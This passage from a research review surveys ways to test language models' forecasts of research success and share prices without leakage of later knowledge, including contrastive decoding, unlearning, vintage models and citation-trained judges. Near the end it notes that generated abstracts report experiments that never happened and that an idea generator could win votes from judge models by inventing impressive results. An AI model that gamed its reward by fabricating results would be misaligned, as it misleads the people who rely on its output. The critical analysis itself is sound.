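Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, leave the input alone and correct the output. Their method, FinCAD, is for models that trade shares in backtests. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score, and FinCAD computes two sets of scores. One comes from the normal prompt, with the company, the date and the financial data. The other comes from a prompt that omits the data and urges the model to recall what happened. The adjusted score for each word is

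(1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory,

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that with the data the model gives "buy" 3 and "sell" 2, which means a 73% chance of "buy" if these are the only options. From memory alone it gives them 2.5 and 0.5. With α = 1, "buy" gets 2 × 3 − 2.5 = 3.5 and "sell" gets 2 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.5. The model's memory accounted for its whole preference, and the corrected model is undecided.

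An automatic search uses up to 200 past share-price movements to find the wording that best brings out each model's memory. FinCAD then sets α separately for each company and date. α is high when the model is more confident than usual about that company, and when its confidence varies widely between dates, since steady confidence suggests a general opinion of the company. After the training cutoff, confidence should drop and α should fall to zero.

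In backtests covering 2010 to 2020, the correction cut the returns of Qwen2.5-14B by an average of 45.4% on five very large companies. Starting with $100,000 and trading Nvidia shares, the model ended with $237,000 with the correction and $1,089,000 without it. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, its results on three of the five companies did not change. The correction mostly spared other abilities, but DeepSeek-7B-Chat scored 21.3 percentage points lower on a set of school mathematics problems.

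Nobody knows what Qwen would have earned without its memory, so a lower return does not show that the correction was right. Li, Wang and Ma therefore checked whether the backtest ranked eleven models in the same order as their 2025 results. FinCAD raised the average rank correlation from 0.779 to 0.846, where 1 means identical order. Hiding names lowered it to 0.547, and a stronger instruction lowered it to 0.482. The improvement disappeared when they left out Qwen2.5-14B, and the comparison covers only one year. A stricter check would apply the method to twins like those of Zhang and Stadie, where the clean twin shows what a forecast looks like without memory of the outcome.

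The FinCAD paper says that the method removes only part of the memory. By Zhang and Stadie's formula for partial leaks, a memory with half the influence of a complete one still gives the model three-quarters of the benefit. The method would also be hard to apply to research papers because, as with Gao and colleagues' recall test, a model can legitimately judge a paper from its title alone. Subtracting the model's response to the title would remove some of the judgment the tester wants to measure.

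### Unlearning a result and what leads to it

Machine unlearning changes a model's parameters to remove specific knowledge. Developers have mostly used it to remove private data, copyrighted text and dangerous instructions. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes using it to test whether a model can make discoveries. The tester removes a known result, gives the model basic axioms and tools, and checks whether it can derive the result again in a form that a proof checker or a program can verify.

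The model must forget more than the statement of the result. Yang defines the result's forget-closure as the result itself, its paraphrases, the intermediate results that imply it, and any chain of reasoning that would let the model reconstruct it indirectly. His proposal includes no experiment, and he lists known obstacles: facts are entangled, knowledge may be hidden rather than removed, and a little further training can bring forgotten material back.

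Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, using 20 classic algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They rewarded each model for readable answers that did not reveal the target algorithm, until it revealed nothing in 90% to 96% of test questions on average. Then they gave the model up to 128 attempts at a programming problem that needed the algorithm.

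Without hints, 9 of the 20 were not recovered by any model. These included the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method of searching text, which Yang had suggested as a first test. With step-by-step hints, two of the models recovered all 20 at least once, so they could still write the programs. The models failed mainly because they did not find the idea.

The successes are harder to interpret. Gemma-4-12B reinvented Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths in 88.3% of attempts, but unlearning had removed that algorithm less thoroughly than any other in all three models. Zhao and colleagues also did not remove the forget-closure, so the models kept related algorithms. The problem statement specified how fast a solution had to be, which reveals that one exists. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rate as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent.

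A simpler intervention stopped the models from writing the algorithm's name, without changing their parameters. This lowered the recovery rate by an average of 23.2 percentage points across four models. Names seem to help a model retrieve what it knows, so terms from after the cutoff that appear in an archive or a question may both hint at the outcome and help the model recall it.

### Why scientific knowledge is harder to remove

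Models retain scientific claims in forms that the unlearning did not target. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, which came from computer science, medicine and retracted papers. They trained models to forget the answers to one set and tested them on the other, which a model that had lost the claims should also fail.

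The table shows four of their results. Both methods make the unwanted answers less likely while training the model to keep other knowledge, but preference optimisation treats those answers as responses to avoid. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model, claims and method | Targeted questions | Other questions on the same claims | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
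| OLMo-3-7B, computer science, gradient difference | 94% → 58% | 89% → 88% | 59% → 56% |
| OLMo-3-7B, retracted papers, gradient difference | 88% → 45% | 85% → 78% | 59% → 59% |
| Llama-3-8B, medicine, gradient difference | 72% → 56% | 56% → 56% | 65% → 64% |
| Llama-3-8B, medicine, preference optimisation | 72% → 27% | 56% → 15% | 65% → 47% |

In the first three rows, the models mostly lost the answers they had been trained to forget. In the last row, the forgetting extended to the other questions, but the model's general knowledge score also fell by 17 points. Paul and colleagues tested only small models and one family of methods, so better methods may avoid this trade-off.

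A backtest would require a model to forget far more. Suppose a tester tries to return a current model to June 2015 by making it forget that the method in paper A succeeded. The model would still associate the method with the name people later gave it. It would also have learned from textbooks that present older techniques as steps towards the method and paper B's approach as the one it replaced. The papers that A built on became famous because of A, so the model would rate them highly and recognize that A extends important work. Any of these traces would help it pick A over B.

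Past share prices appear in fewer places than scientific knowledge gained after the cutoff. They are in some news reports and price tables, usually beside a company name and a date, which a tester can mask or use to prompt the model to recall the price. The later scientific knowledge often has no date attached, and much of it is about papers written before the cutoff.

Removing every trace of the later methods would take away much of what the model knows about computer vision, and probably some of its programming skill, since it learned from code that uses them. Paul and colleagues tried to make a model forget 170 claims from 76 computer science papers, while a June 2015 cutoff would require removing more than a decade of work in every field.

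The amount to remove also changes with the as-of date. Ding and colleagues point out that whether an answer is admissible depends on the cutoff. A fact from 2017 is forbidden in a test with a 2015 cutoff but is required background in a test with a 2018 cutoff. A tester with several as-of dates would need a separately unlearned model for each, which weakens the main advantage of unlearning over training models from scratch on old text.

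## Models trained only on text from before a date

Developers can train a model that never saw the later text instead of making an existing model forget it. For a test with citation labels, the model's training data must end before the test papers appear. Few existing models meet this condition, and most of those built to meet it are small.

### Why clean cutoffs are scarce

Suppose a model's training data end in March 2026 and the label is a paper's citation count after five years. The first papers the model cannot have read about appear in April 2026, so the first label is available in April 2031. By then the model will be obsolete. OpenAI's stated cutoffs for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are only nineteen months apart.

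The earliest date for a clean test is the training cutoff plus the label horizon, so a clean test today requires a cutoff at least one label horizon ago.

| Label horizon | First label for a model with a March 2026 cutoff | Latest cutoff for a test in October 2026 | Latest cutoff if the test needs a full year of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | April 2027 | October 2025 | October 2024 |
| 2 years | April 2028 | October 2024 | October 2023 |
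| 5 years | April 2031 | October 2021 | October 2020 |
| 10 years | April 2036 | October 2016 | October 2015 |

The last two columns leave out the buffer of a few months that Paleka and colleagues advise. A one-year label allows fairly recent models but mostly measures which papers were fashionable. With a five-year label and a full year of papers, the newest usable model has a cutoff a few months after OpenAI published GPT-3.

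Developers can also train a new model on old text alone, but much less old text is available than recent text. For *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) collected 7 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of good, openly available English text from before 2000, and another 65 billion from 2000 to 2024. By comparison, Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, an ordinary small chat model, was trained on 2.2 trillion tokens.

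### When clean cutoffs were cheap

Before large language models, it was practical to train a separate model for each cutoff year. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) used about 3 million abstracts to give each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They ranked materials by how similar the list for each material's name was to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. A material could rank high even if no abstract mentioned it together with that word.

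To test the method, they trained 18 versions, each on abstracts from before a different year between 2001 and 2018. Each version listed the 50 materials that looked most promising among those not yet studied as thermoelectrics. Within five years, researchers studied these materials as thermoelectrics about eight times as often as random unstudied materials, but only three times as often as materials with a suitable electronic structure. As with Gracia's biomedical topics, much of the advantage depended on the comparison group. The compound CuGaTe₂ would have been among the top five predictions four years before its first report as a thermoelectric in 2012.

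In *Predicting research trends with semantic and neural networks with an application in quantum physics*, Krenn and Zeilinger (2020) built a network of physics concepts from 750,000 papers, linking two concepts if a paper studied them together. They trained a small neural network on past states of the concept network to predict which unlinked pairs researchers would link in the following years, and checked its predictions against what physicists later did.

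Neither method leaks later knowledge through pretraining, because the model is trained from scratch each time. Hindsight can still enter if a tester compiles the list of concepts from recent papers. The labels record only that somebody studied a material or a pair of concepts, not whether the work was worth doing. Neither model can follow an argument. Given the abstracts of papers A and B, it could compare the words in them but not judge whether the method in A was likely to work.

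### Yearly models from 1999 to 2024

Language models can read the abstracts, but training one for each year costs far more. Finance researchers were the first to take up the problem of leakage, because a strategy that looks profitable only through leakage loses money when traded.

He et al. made two models for each year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT fills in missing words, and ChronoGPT continues a text. The 1999 version of ChronoBERT was trained on the same 7 billion tokens about 70 times, and each later version continued training on the next year's text. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 1999 ChronoBERT scored 84.7 and the 2024 version scored 85.5. Llama 3.1, which is more than fifty times larger, scored 86.3.

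Following instructions was much harder. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues turned ChronoGPT into a chat model and compared its answers with those of the Qwen chat model, which is of similar size but was trained on about 31 times as much text. An automatic judge preferred the 1999 version's answers in 12.6% of comparisons and the 2024 version's in 16.8%, where equally good models would each win half.

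*DatedGPT* is a family of twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web pages. The developers sorted the pages by the date a crawler saved them, so a page may be older than its assigned date but cannot contain later text. Across seven standard tests, the models' average scores range from 39.4 to 41.8, so missing a decade of text did little harm when the amount of training was the same. For cutoffs since about 2013, small training budgets may therefore limit these models more than a shortage of text does.

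A tester could use these models to run the worked case without leakage. DatedGPT's 2014 version was trained on no text about papers A and B, which date from June 2015, and their five-year labels have been available since 2020. But the chat versions score only about 23% to 24% on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing among four options gives 25%. A model that cannot answer exam questions in a field is unlikely to judge its abstracts well, so if it fails the backtest, the tester learns little about whether a capable model could have predicted the outcome.

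#### Measuring leakage with weak models

Finance researchers use such models to estimate a lower bound on performance without leakage. When ChronoGPT's chat version traded on news, its return relative to risk was 0.95, against 1.76 for a larger modern model. He and colleagues conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictability remains without leakage. The rest could come from leakage or from the larger model's better reading of the news.

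Comparing members of one family avoids part of this problem. DatedGPT's developers split each signal into what a model from the year before would have given and what the 2024 model added. They did the same for PIT, a family of yearly models with 4 billion parameters. In the versions without instruction tuning, a one-standard-deviation rise in the added part was associated with an extra next-day return of 0.40 percentage points for PIT, 0.08 for DatedGPT and nothing detectable for ChronoGPT. Weak models may be unable to use leaked information, in which case tests on these families understate leakage in frontier models. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, though, because DatedGPT's added return was larger than PIT's after instruction tuning.

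### Models that stop before 1931

Other developers have chosen much earlier cutoffs, partly to study history and partly because old books are out of copyright. The table compares some of their models with two modern ones, using scores from *A Language Model from 1913*. Random guessing would score about 25% on both tests.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Grade-school science | Sentence completion |
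|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | London texts | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | About 22 billion tokens | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | Web pages | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | Modern text | 77.4% | 65.9% |

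Another family, Ranke-4B, comes from economic historians, who trained it on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

The tests are modern, which puts models trained on old text at a disadvantage. When TypewriterLM's developers rewrote sentence-completion questions in the style of the 1800s, its score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. TypewriterLM was still well behind Qwen3-4B on the rewritten questions, but talkie came close to Qwen3-4B.

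#### talkie

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of these models. Its training text consists of English-language books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases up to the end of 1930. Works from that period are out of copyright in the United States.

To measure how much training on old text hurt performance, the researchers trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation. The two models did similarly on core language and arithmetic tasks, but the twin did clearly better on knowledge questions. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved this gap.

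Some of the rest probably comes from scanning errors. All the text had to be scanned from paper, and the software that converts scans to text makes mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Because" became "J)ecause". They found that a model trained on such scans reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems built on language models make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts, which leaks later knowledge into the training text. The team is building its own transcription system to avoid this.

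Some text from after the cutoff got into talkie's training data, although its developers had tried to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases. When they asked who was president in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed laws he had signed. It also gave some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from a modern document with a wrong date, or from an introduction or footnote that an editor added to an old book.

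Turning talkie into a chat model created another way for modern text to influence it. To avoid training on modern conversations, the developers made instructions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones the judge preferred. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like a modern website.

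A modern judge could do more damage in a test of research judgment. If talkie discussed which areas of 1930 physics deserved more work, the judge might favor answers that match what happened later. This would pass hindsight to talkie even with no later documents in its training data. DatedGPT and TypewriterLM reduce this risk by building answers almost entirely from the words of a source document written before the cutoff, though a modern model still helped choose or write the examples.

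#### Whether a 1930 model stands in 1930

According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's output described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but included possible clashes between China and Japan. Its description of 2026 had steamships connecting London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. This description reads more like the mid-nineteenth century than 1930, which is plausible for a model trained on a century or more of text without any special weight on its last year.

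*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question asks for an answer that fits a particular time and place, such as one from an American encyclopedia of 1897. A classifier dated the answers from talkie's chat version 12.6 years too late on average. GPT-6 Astra, told to write for the same date, was off by 4.0 years.

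The ranking of the models depended on how they were tested. When the researchers compared the probabilities that open models gave to genuine and false answers, talkie's base version had the best Brier score, 0.157, against 0.161 for the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B. When the models had to write their own answers, talkie's chat version got 23% of the knowledge and inference questions right and GPT-6 Astra got 96%.

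A tester who uses a vintage model should therefore read its probabilities for A and B instead of asking for a written verdict. Despite its success, GPT-6 Astra can't replace a vintage model, because it can imitate a writer of 1897 but still knows what came after. Underwood and colleagues suggest that better reflection in modern models, rather than restricted training, may produce plausible historical chatbots. Such chatbots may be good enough for a history lesson, but a backtest needs a model that doesn't know what happened after the cutoff.

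Levine and colleagues hoped to release a successor to talkie, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They also estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. The successor seems to have been late, because Underwood and colleagues still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie in a study that included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

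### Checking that a cutoff holds

Sorting training text by date can still let later material through if the recorded dates are wrong. TypewriterLM's developers traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a library catalogue. The catalogue gave the year of printing for books, but for journals and other series it sometimes gave the year the series began, so a much later volume could be dated before 1913. This error is especially serious for a backtest of research judgment, because most scientific literature appears in long-running journals.

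Outsiders need the training text to search for such errors. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing talkie*, a note on the release, that the developers had published the model but not the text. Without the text, outsiders can only probe the model.

#### Asking for presidents

He et al. had each yearly model name the winners of American presidential elections. The chat versions got 67 of 83 right for elections before their cutoffs and none for later ones. This is some evidence against gross errors, but there were at most five later elections for any model. The test is also informative only if a model can name the presidents it has read about. ChronoBERT's 1999 version gave "Roosevelt" as the winner in 1992, so its failure to name Barack Obama is weak evidence that it had read no later text.

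#### Measuring surprise

Language models tend to assign lower probabilities to text about unfamiliar events. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable each was under the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In tests on company news, DatedGPT's developers found a similar turning point at each model's cutoff.

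*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) shows how much such a curve can miss. Liu wanted to train a Chinese model on nothing written after 1840, but his collections of old books had no publication dates. He initially dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection mostly ended in 1644 but contained scattered twentieth-century material.

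Liu re-dated the books with the help of a modern language model and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later rulers or scholars. He tested the new model on court histories written after 1840 that describe events before and after that date. Its surprise, measured relative to a modern model's, was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The ratio was about 1.00 for modern models without such a cutoff.

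The curve rose gradually from the 1820s because the court records in the training text end in 1820. It therefore reflected which sources the model had read, not a single cutoff year. Liu also searched the corpus for later names and dates that his cleaning rules had not used. He found at least four books written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor. His probes of the model had not revealed any of this later text.

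#### Testing recall

TypewriterLM's developers asked several models about 1,744 historical events and had a modern model grade the answers. In the table, an answer counts as right if it added correct information about the event, even if it left out the year.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Second rate divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
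| TypewriterLM, chat version | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

TypewriterLM seems to leak less than talkie, but it also retains much less of what it was supposed to learn. The last column adjusts for this, and there TypewriterLM looks worse. The figures are rough because the rates after the cutoff are based on fewer than ten events per model, and some correct answers may be guesses.

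These rates are small, but an average over famous events doesn't reliably predict the rate for any one research question. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with planted leaks, a single document about a question improved the model's Brier score on that question by about 0.01. One misdated journal volume could have a similar effect on a question about the research it contains. Testers can reduce this risk by searching the training text for names, methods and later terms related to each test question, which is much easier than cleaning the whole collection.

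### Relativity and quantum theory from old text

The best-known attempt to get a discovery out of a vintage model is Machina Mirabilis, by the researcher Michael Hla. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a 3.3-billion-parameter model, listed as GPT-1900 in the tables above, that Hla trained on books and American newspapers from before 1900 to see whether it could work out quantum mechanics. He also trained a version with a 1905 cutoff on about 40 billion tokens. According to its model card, which AlphaNeural's *gpt1905 d34* reproduces, the training text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the photon.

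Shalyt and colleagues cite Machina Mirabilis as an attempt at Hassabis's 1911 test. They do not count it as a success, since they conclude that no AI system has yet made a discovery by using a new principle.

GPT-1900 scored 23.9% on the harder set of grade-school science questions, which is no better than guessing. A model that cannot answer such questions would not be expected to derive relativity even if it were inventive. Its failure to do so would therefore be little evidence about whether AI can discover theories.

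A success would also be hard to interpret. According to TypewriterLM's developers, Hla's chat version learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models wrote freely. Even if these answers never mention photons, they may reflect hindsight by treating the puzzles that later proved important as the interesting ones.

Anyone who writes prompts for such a test also knows which observations mattered. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results, and part of the discovery was choosing which to pursue, so a prompt that describes how light knocks electrons out of metal gives away one that led to quantum theory. Graders have hindsight too. If a model wrote that energy might pass between bodies in fixed portions, a modern reader would recognise quantum theory, while a reader in 1900 might have seen one loose speculation among many.

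A control could test whether the 1905 model's good answers reflect insight or generous grading. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays, a form of radiation that other laboratories could not find. A tester could give the model descriptions of N-rays and of real effects, then mix its answers with answers to prompts that contain no evidence. Graders would score them all without knowing which were which. If the model explained N-rays as readily as the photoelectric effect, its better guesses about light would be weak evidence of judgment.

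More test cases would help too. Levine and colleagues propose asking vintage models for inventions that came after their cutoffs, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on photocopying. All three are famous successes, so the list has the same flaw as Gracia's sofosbuvir example. The patent archives of the 1930s also contain many ideas that never succeeded, and a model with research judgment should be able to rank the helicopter above most of them.

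## Training experiments with later outcomes as the reward

Vintage models have little or no information about the future, but most are too weak to judge a research abstract. Other researchers start with a capable modern model and reward it when its choice between papers matches the later record. After this training, models pick the more successful paper more often than before, even among papers that appeared after the models' release. They may have learned research judgment, or only which topics are popular and how successful papers tend to read.

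### Training a judge on citations

Tong and colleagues drew the judge's 720,341 training pairs, matched by field and date, from 2.1 million arXiv papers. Of these pairs, 83% are from physics and only about 10% are from computer science.

For each pair, the model reads two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and names one paper. It does this eight times. A program gives a reward of 1 to each answer that names the better-cited paper and 0 to the rest. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others in its group:

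advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose six of the eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. GRPO adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The model learns only from pairs that get both right and wrong answers, because if all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point.

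The reward depends only on the chosen paper. A model can earn it with poor reasoning, so the written reasoning is weak evidence of why the model made its choice.

The training question also doesn't require forecasting. The prompt gives the date as 10 December 2025 and asks which paper has more citations. It sets no earlier cutoff date, so for a pair from 2015 the model may use anything it learned in training. In one test pair from that year, the 30-billion-parameter judge picked a paper on hybrid quantum-classical algorithms, and its reasoning included the claim that thousands of papers cite the algorithm. For a 2018 paper on the software library Open3D, its reasoning included a citation count of over 10,000.

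### Scores under the two-order rule

Tong and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 pairs of held-out papers from the training period and on 904 pairs from 2025. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model got right in both orders.

| Model | Training-period pairs, before → after training | 2025 pairs, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3 → 61.9 | 23.3 → 66.3 |
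| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5 → 81.5 | 59.3 → 73.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1 → 77.3 | 64.7 → 80.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7 → 82.7 | 71.7 → 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, no extra training | 81.6 | not tested |

The 30B judge beat GPT-5.4 Thinking by 11 pairs in 1,000, a difference that could easily be chance. In computer science, the field closest to AI research, GPT-5.4 was ahead, 87.5% to 83.5%. Both models probably benefited from memory, since some of these papers had been in print for many years.

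The two-order rule makes the gains hard to interpret. A model's ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is the share of pairs it gets right both times plus half the share on which its answers conflict. Before training, Qwen3-30B scored 71.7% on the 2025 pairs under this rule, so its ordinary accuracy was between 71.7%, if its answers never conflicted, and 85.9%, if every failure was a conflict. After training, the range is 83.1% to 91.6%. The 11.4-point gain could therefore reflect better choices, more consistent choices or both.

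The rule affects weak models most. On pairs of conference submissions labeled by peer reviewers' scores, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 1.6% to 73.7%. Much of that gain came from losing its position bias.

### What the judge could know about 2025

Tong and colleagues tested each model on papers that appeared after the underlying model's release. Qwen3-30B came out at the end of July 2025, and its test used 194 pairs from September to December. Its accuracy on these rose from 69.6% to 81.4% after training. That gain of 11.8 percentage points, or about 23 pairs, is close to the gain on all 904 pairs, so memory of the test papers doesn't explain the improvement.

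The rewards are a more likely source of leakage. Tong and colleagues collected papers until 7 December 2025 and dated the prompt three days later, so the citation counts behind the rewards probably run to about then. If so, the reward for a 2024 paper includes citations from throughout 2025, and the judge would have learned which topics were attracting citations in the year the test papers appeared. A developer working on 31 December 2024 could not have known this. Testing only on papers published after the model's release doesn't prevent this leak, but freezing the training counts at the end of 2024 would.

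Older models also did worse on the newer papers. After training, the four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which Alibaba released in September 2024, scored seven to eight points lower on the 2025 pairs than on the training-period pairs. The Qwen3 models, released in the summer of 2025, did as well or better on the 2025 pairs, and their scores held up in the September to December window. The most likely reason is the recency effect, since a judge probably needs to know the current state of a field to tell which new paper will be cited. But the two sets of pairs may also differ in difficulty. If recency is the cause, the skill carries over to new papers but fades as the field changes, so a laboratory would have to keep retraining its judge.

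The 2025 test also measures only quick success. The papers from the September to December window were only about seven to eleven months old when Tong and colleagues counted their citations. The winner had to lead by at least 32 citations in computer science and physics, and by at least 12 in other fields. The judge's 83.1% is therefore evidence that it can identify papers that gain many citations within months, but not that it can recognise lasting importance.

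### Using the judge to reward new ideas

Tong and colleagues also used the 4B judge to train a second model to propose ideas. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It writes eight versions, the judge compares each pair, and each version's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Training then uses GRPO as before. The training set contained 4,000 papers from January to July 2025.

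To test the result, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro which of two ideas would be cited more, and took the majority vote. Ideas from the trained 30B model beat those from its untrained version in 81.5% of cases, and in 83.0% when the starting papers came from August to December. Against ideas from the three voting models, the 30B model's average win rate was 30.3% before training and 54.2% after.

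Nobody carried out any of these ideas, so the win rates measure only what other language models prefer. A control experiment suggests that this limitation matters. When Tong and colleagues used a 4B model with no citation training as the judge, the idea generator still beat its original version 73.0% of the time, and 70.5% of the time on the later papers. Training the judge on citations raised those rates by 8.5 and 12.5 points. More than half of the improvement over a 50% win rate therefore came without any citation data.

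Tong and colleagues defend the vote by noting that the same three models pick the better-cited paper in 84.4% of their benchmark's pairs. But those papers are published, and the voters may remember some of them. Their abstracts also describe real work, whereas the generated abstracts report experiments that never happened. One reports that a proposed training method recovers correct answers the original model could not reach, although nobody had built the method. The untrained model invents results too, but a generator could learn to invent more impressive ones and win votes without better ideas. Gemini's stated reasons for preferring one of the trained model's proposals included that it was "better-branded".

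### Models trained on other outcomes

Some researchers have used benchmark results instead of citations. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model to predict which of two methods in the same paper did better on more benchmarks. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used scores from public leaderboards, which rank methods on a shared test.

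Other work also uses citations but replaces the choice between two papers. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) sorted papers into five bands by citations per year. Cao and colleagues predicted a paper's citation count at each of its first five years, without using reinforcement learning. Their system, LLM4Impact, feeds a paper's text and a summary of its citation network into a language model with fixed parameters, and trains small added components to turn the output into a forecast.

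| Study | Label | Divide between training and test | Comparison | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | More citations of two papers | Papers up to 2024, then papers from 2025 | 71.7%, same model before training | 83.1% |
| Wen and colleagues | More benchmark wins of two ideas | At least one test idea from after 1 June 2024 | 51.9%, GPT-4.1 with literature search | 77.0% |
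| Mule and colleagues | Higher leaderboard score of two ideas | Different ideas, same spread of years | 61.1%, GPT-5 | 77.1% |
| Kale and colleagues | Citations per year, in five bands | Different papers, same years (2010–2024) | 27.7%, GPT-5 | 48.0% |
| Cao and colleagues | Citations in the first five years | 2005–2017, then 2018–2020 | Error of 0.844, rival methods | Error of 0.786 |

The rows are not comparable because the first three studies use the two-order rule, while Kale uses five bands, where guessing would give about 20%.

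#### Which studies test the future

Mule and colleagues split their 11,488 pairs by idea and gave the training and test sets a similar spread of years. A model could therefore learn from 2023 results which approaches had won and use that knowledge to judge a pair from 2019. Their score of 77.1% shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn patterns in leaderboard results, but it does not measure forecasting.

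A harder test used 705 pairs of papers from 2024 onwards in fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis. The best trained model scored 49.1%, and the version that had scored 77.1% fell to 45.7%. GPT-5, with no extra training, scored 46.0%, so its 16-point deficit on the main test disappeared when the field and the period changed. The trained model may have already seen even these later papers, because its base, Qwen3-8B, dates from 2025.

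Kale and colleagues also drew their test papers from the same period as their training papers, and the citation counts for both date from March 2026. Their judge placed 48.0% of papers in the right citation band and 90.6% within one band of it. Like other balanced tests, this one understates the false alarms a laboratory would see when searching for the few papers with 40 or more citations a year, because it had roughly equal numbers of papers in each band.

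Cao and colleagues were stricter. They trained on older papers, tested on newer ones, and counted only the citations that neighbouring papers had when the paper in question appeared. Even so, the five-year count of a 2017 paper includes citations up to 2022, which overlap with the test period of 2018 to 2020. They found that language models asked directly for citation counts did worst of all the methods, and they argue from this that memory did not help. The result rules out recall of exact counts, but the models may still have had a vaguer sense of which papers became famous, which the added components could have learned to use.

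#### Wen and colleagues' test by date

Wen and colleagues compared two ideas only if they came from the same paper, so that both had been tested under similar conditions. They required at least three benchmarks and removed ties. A language model extracted the descriptions, with instructions to leave out the results, and 16 students checked the 1,585 test pairs against the original papers. The share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% in the first round of checks to 2.5% in the fourth.

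The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs to name the winner directly. When they instead trained it on its own reasoning that had led to correct answers, its accuracy was 48.0%. Before each prediction, the system searched for related papers from before June 2024 and summarised their full text. Some of these texts may have been later revisions, which would help the system only indirectly.

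Wen and colleagues say that untrained models, which score about 52%, do no better than random guessing. Mule and colleagues put chance at 25% under the two-order rule, so GPT-4.1 may have had some skill before training.

Training improved GPT-3.5 much less, from 45.0% to 53.7%. Its knowledge ended in September 2021, almost three years before the test ideas. Wen and colleagues suspect that both weaker reasoning and outdated knowledge held it back, which fits the decline of the older Qwen models on 2025 papers.

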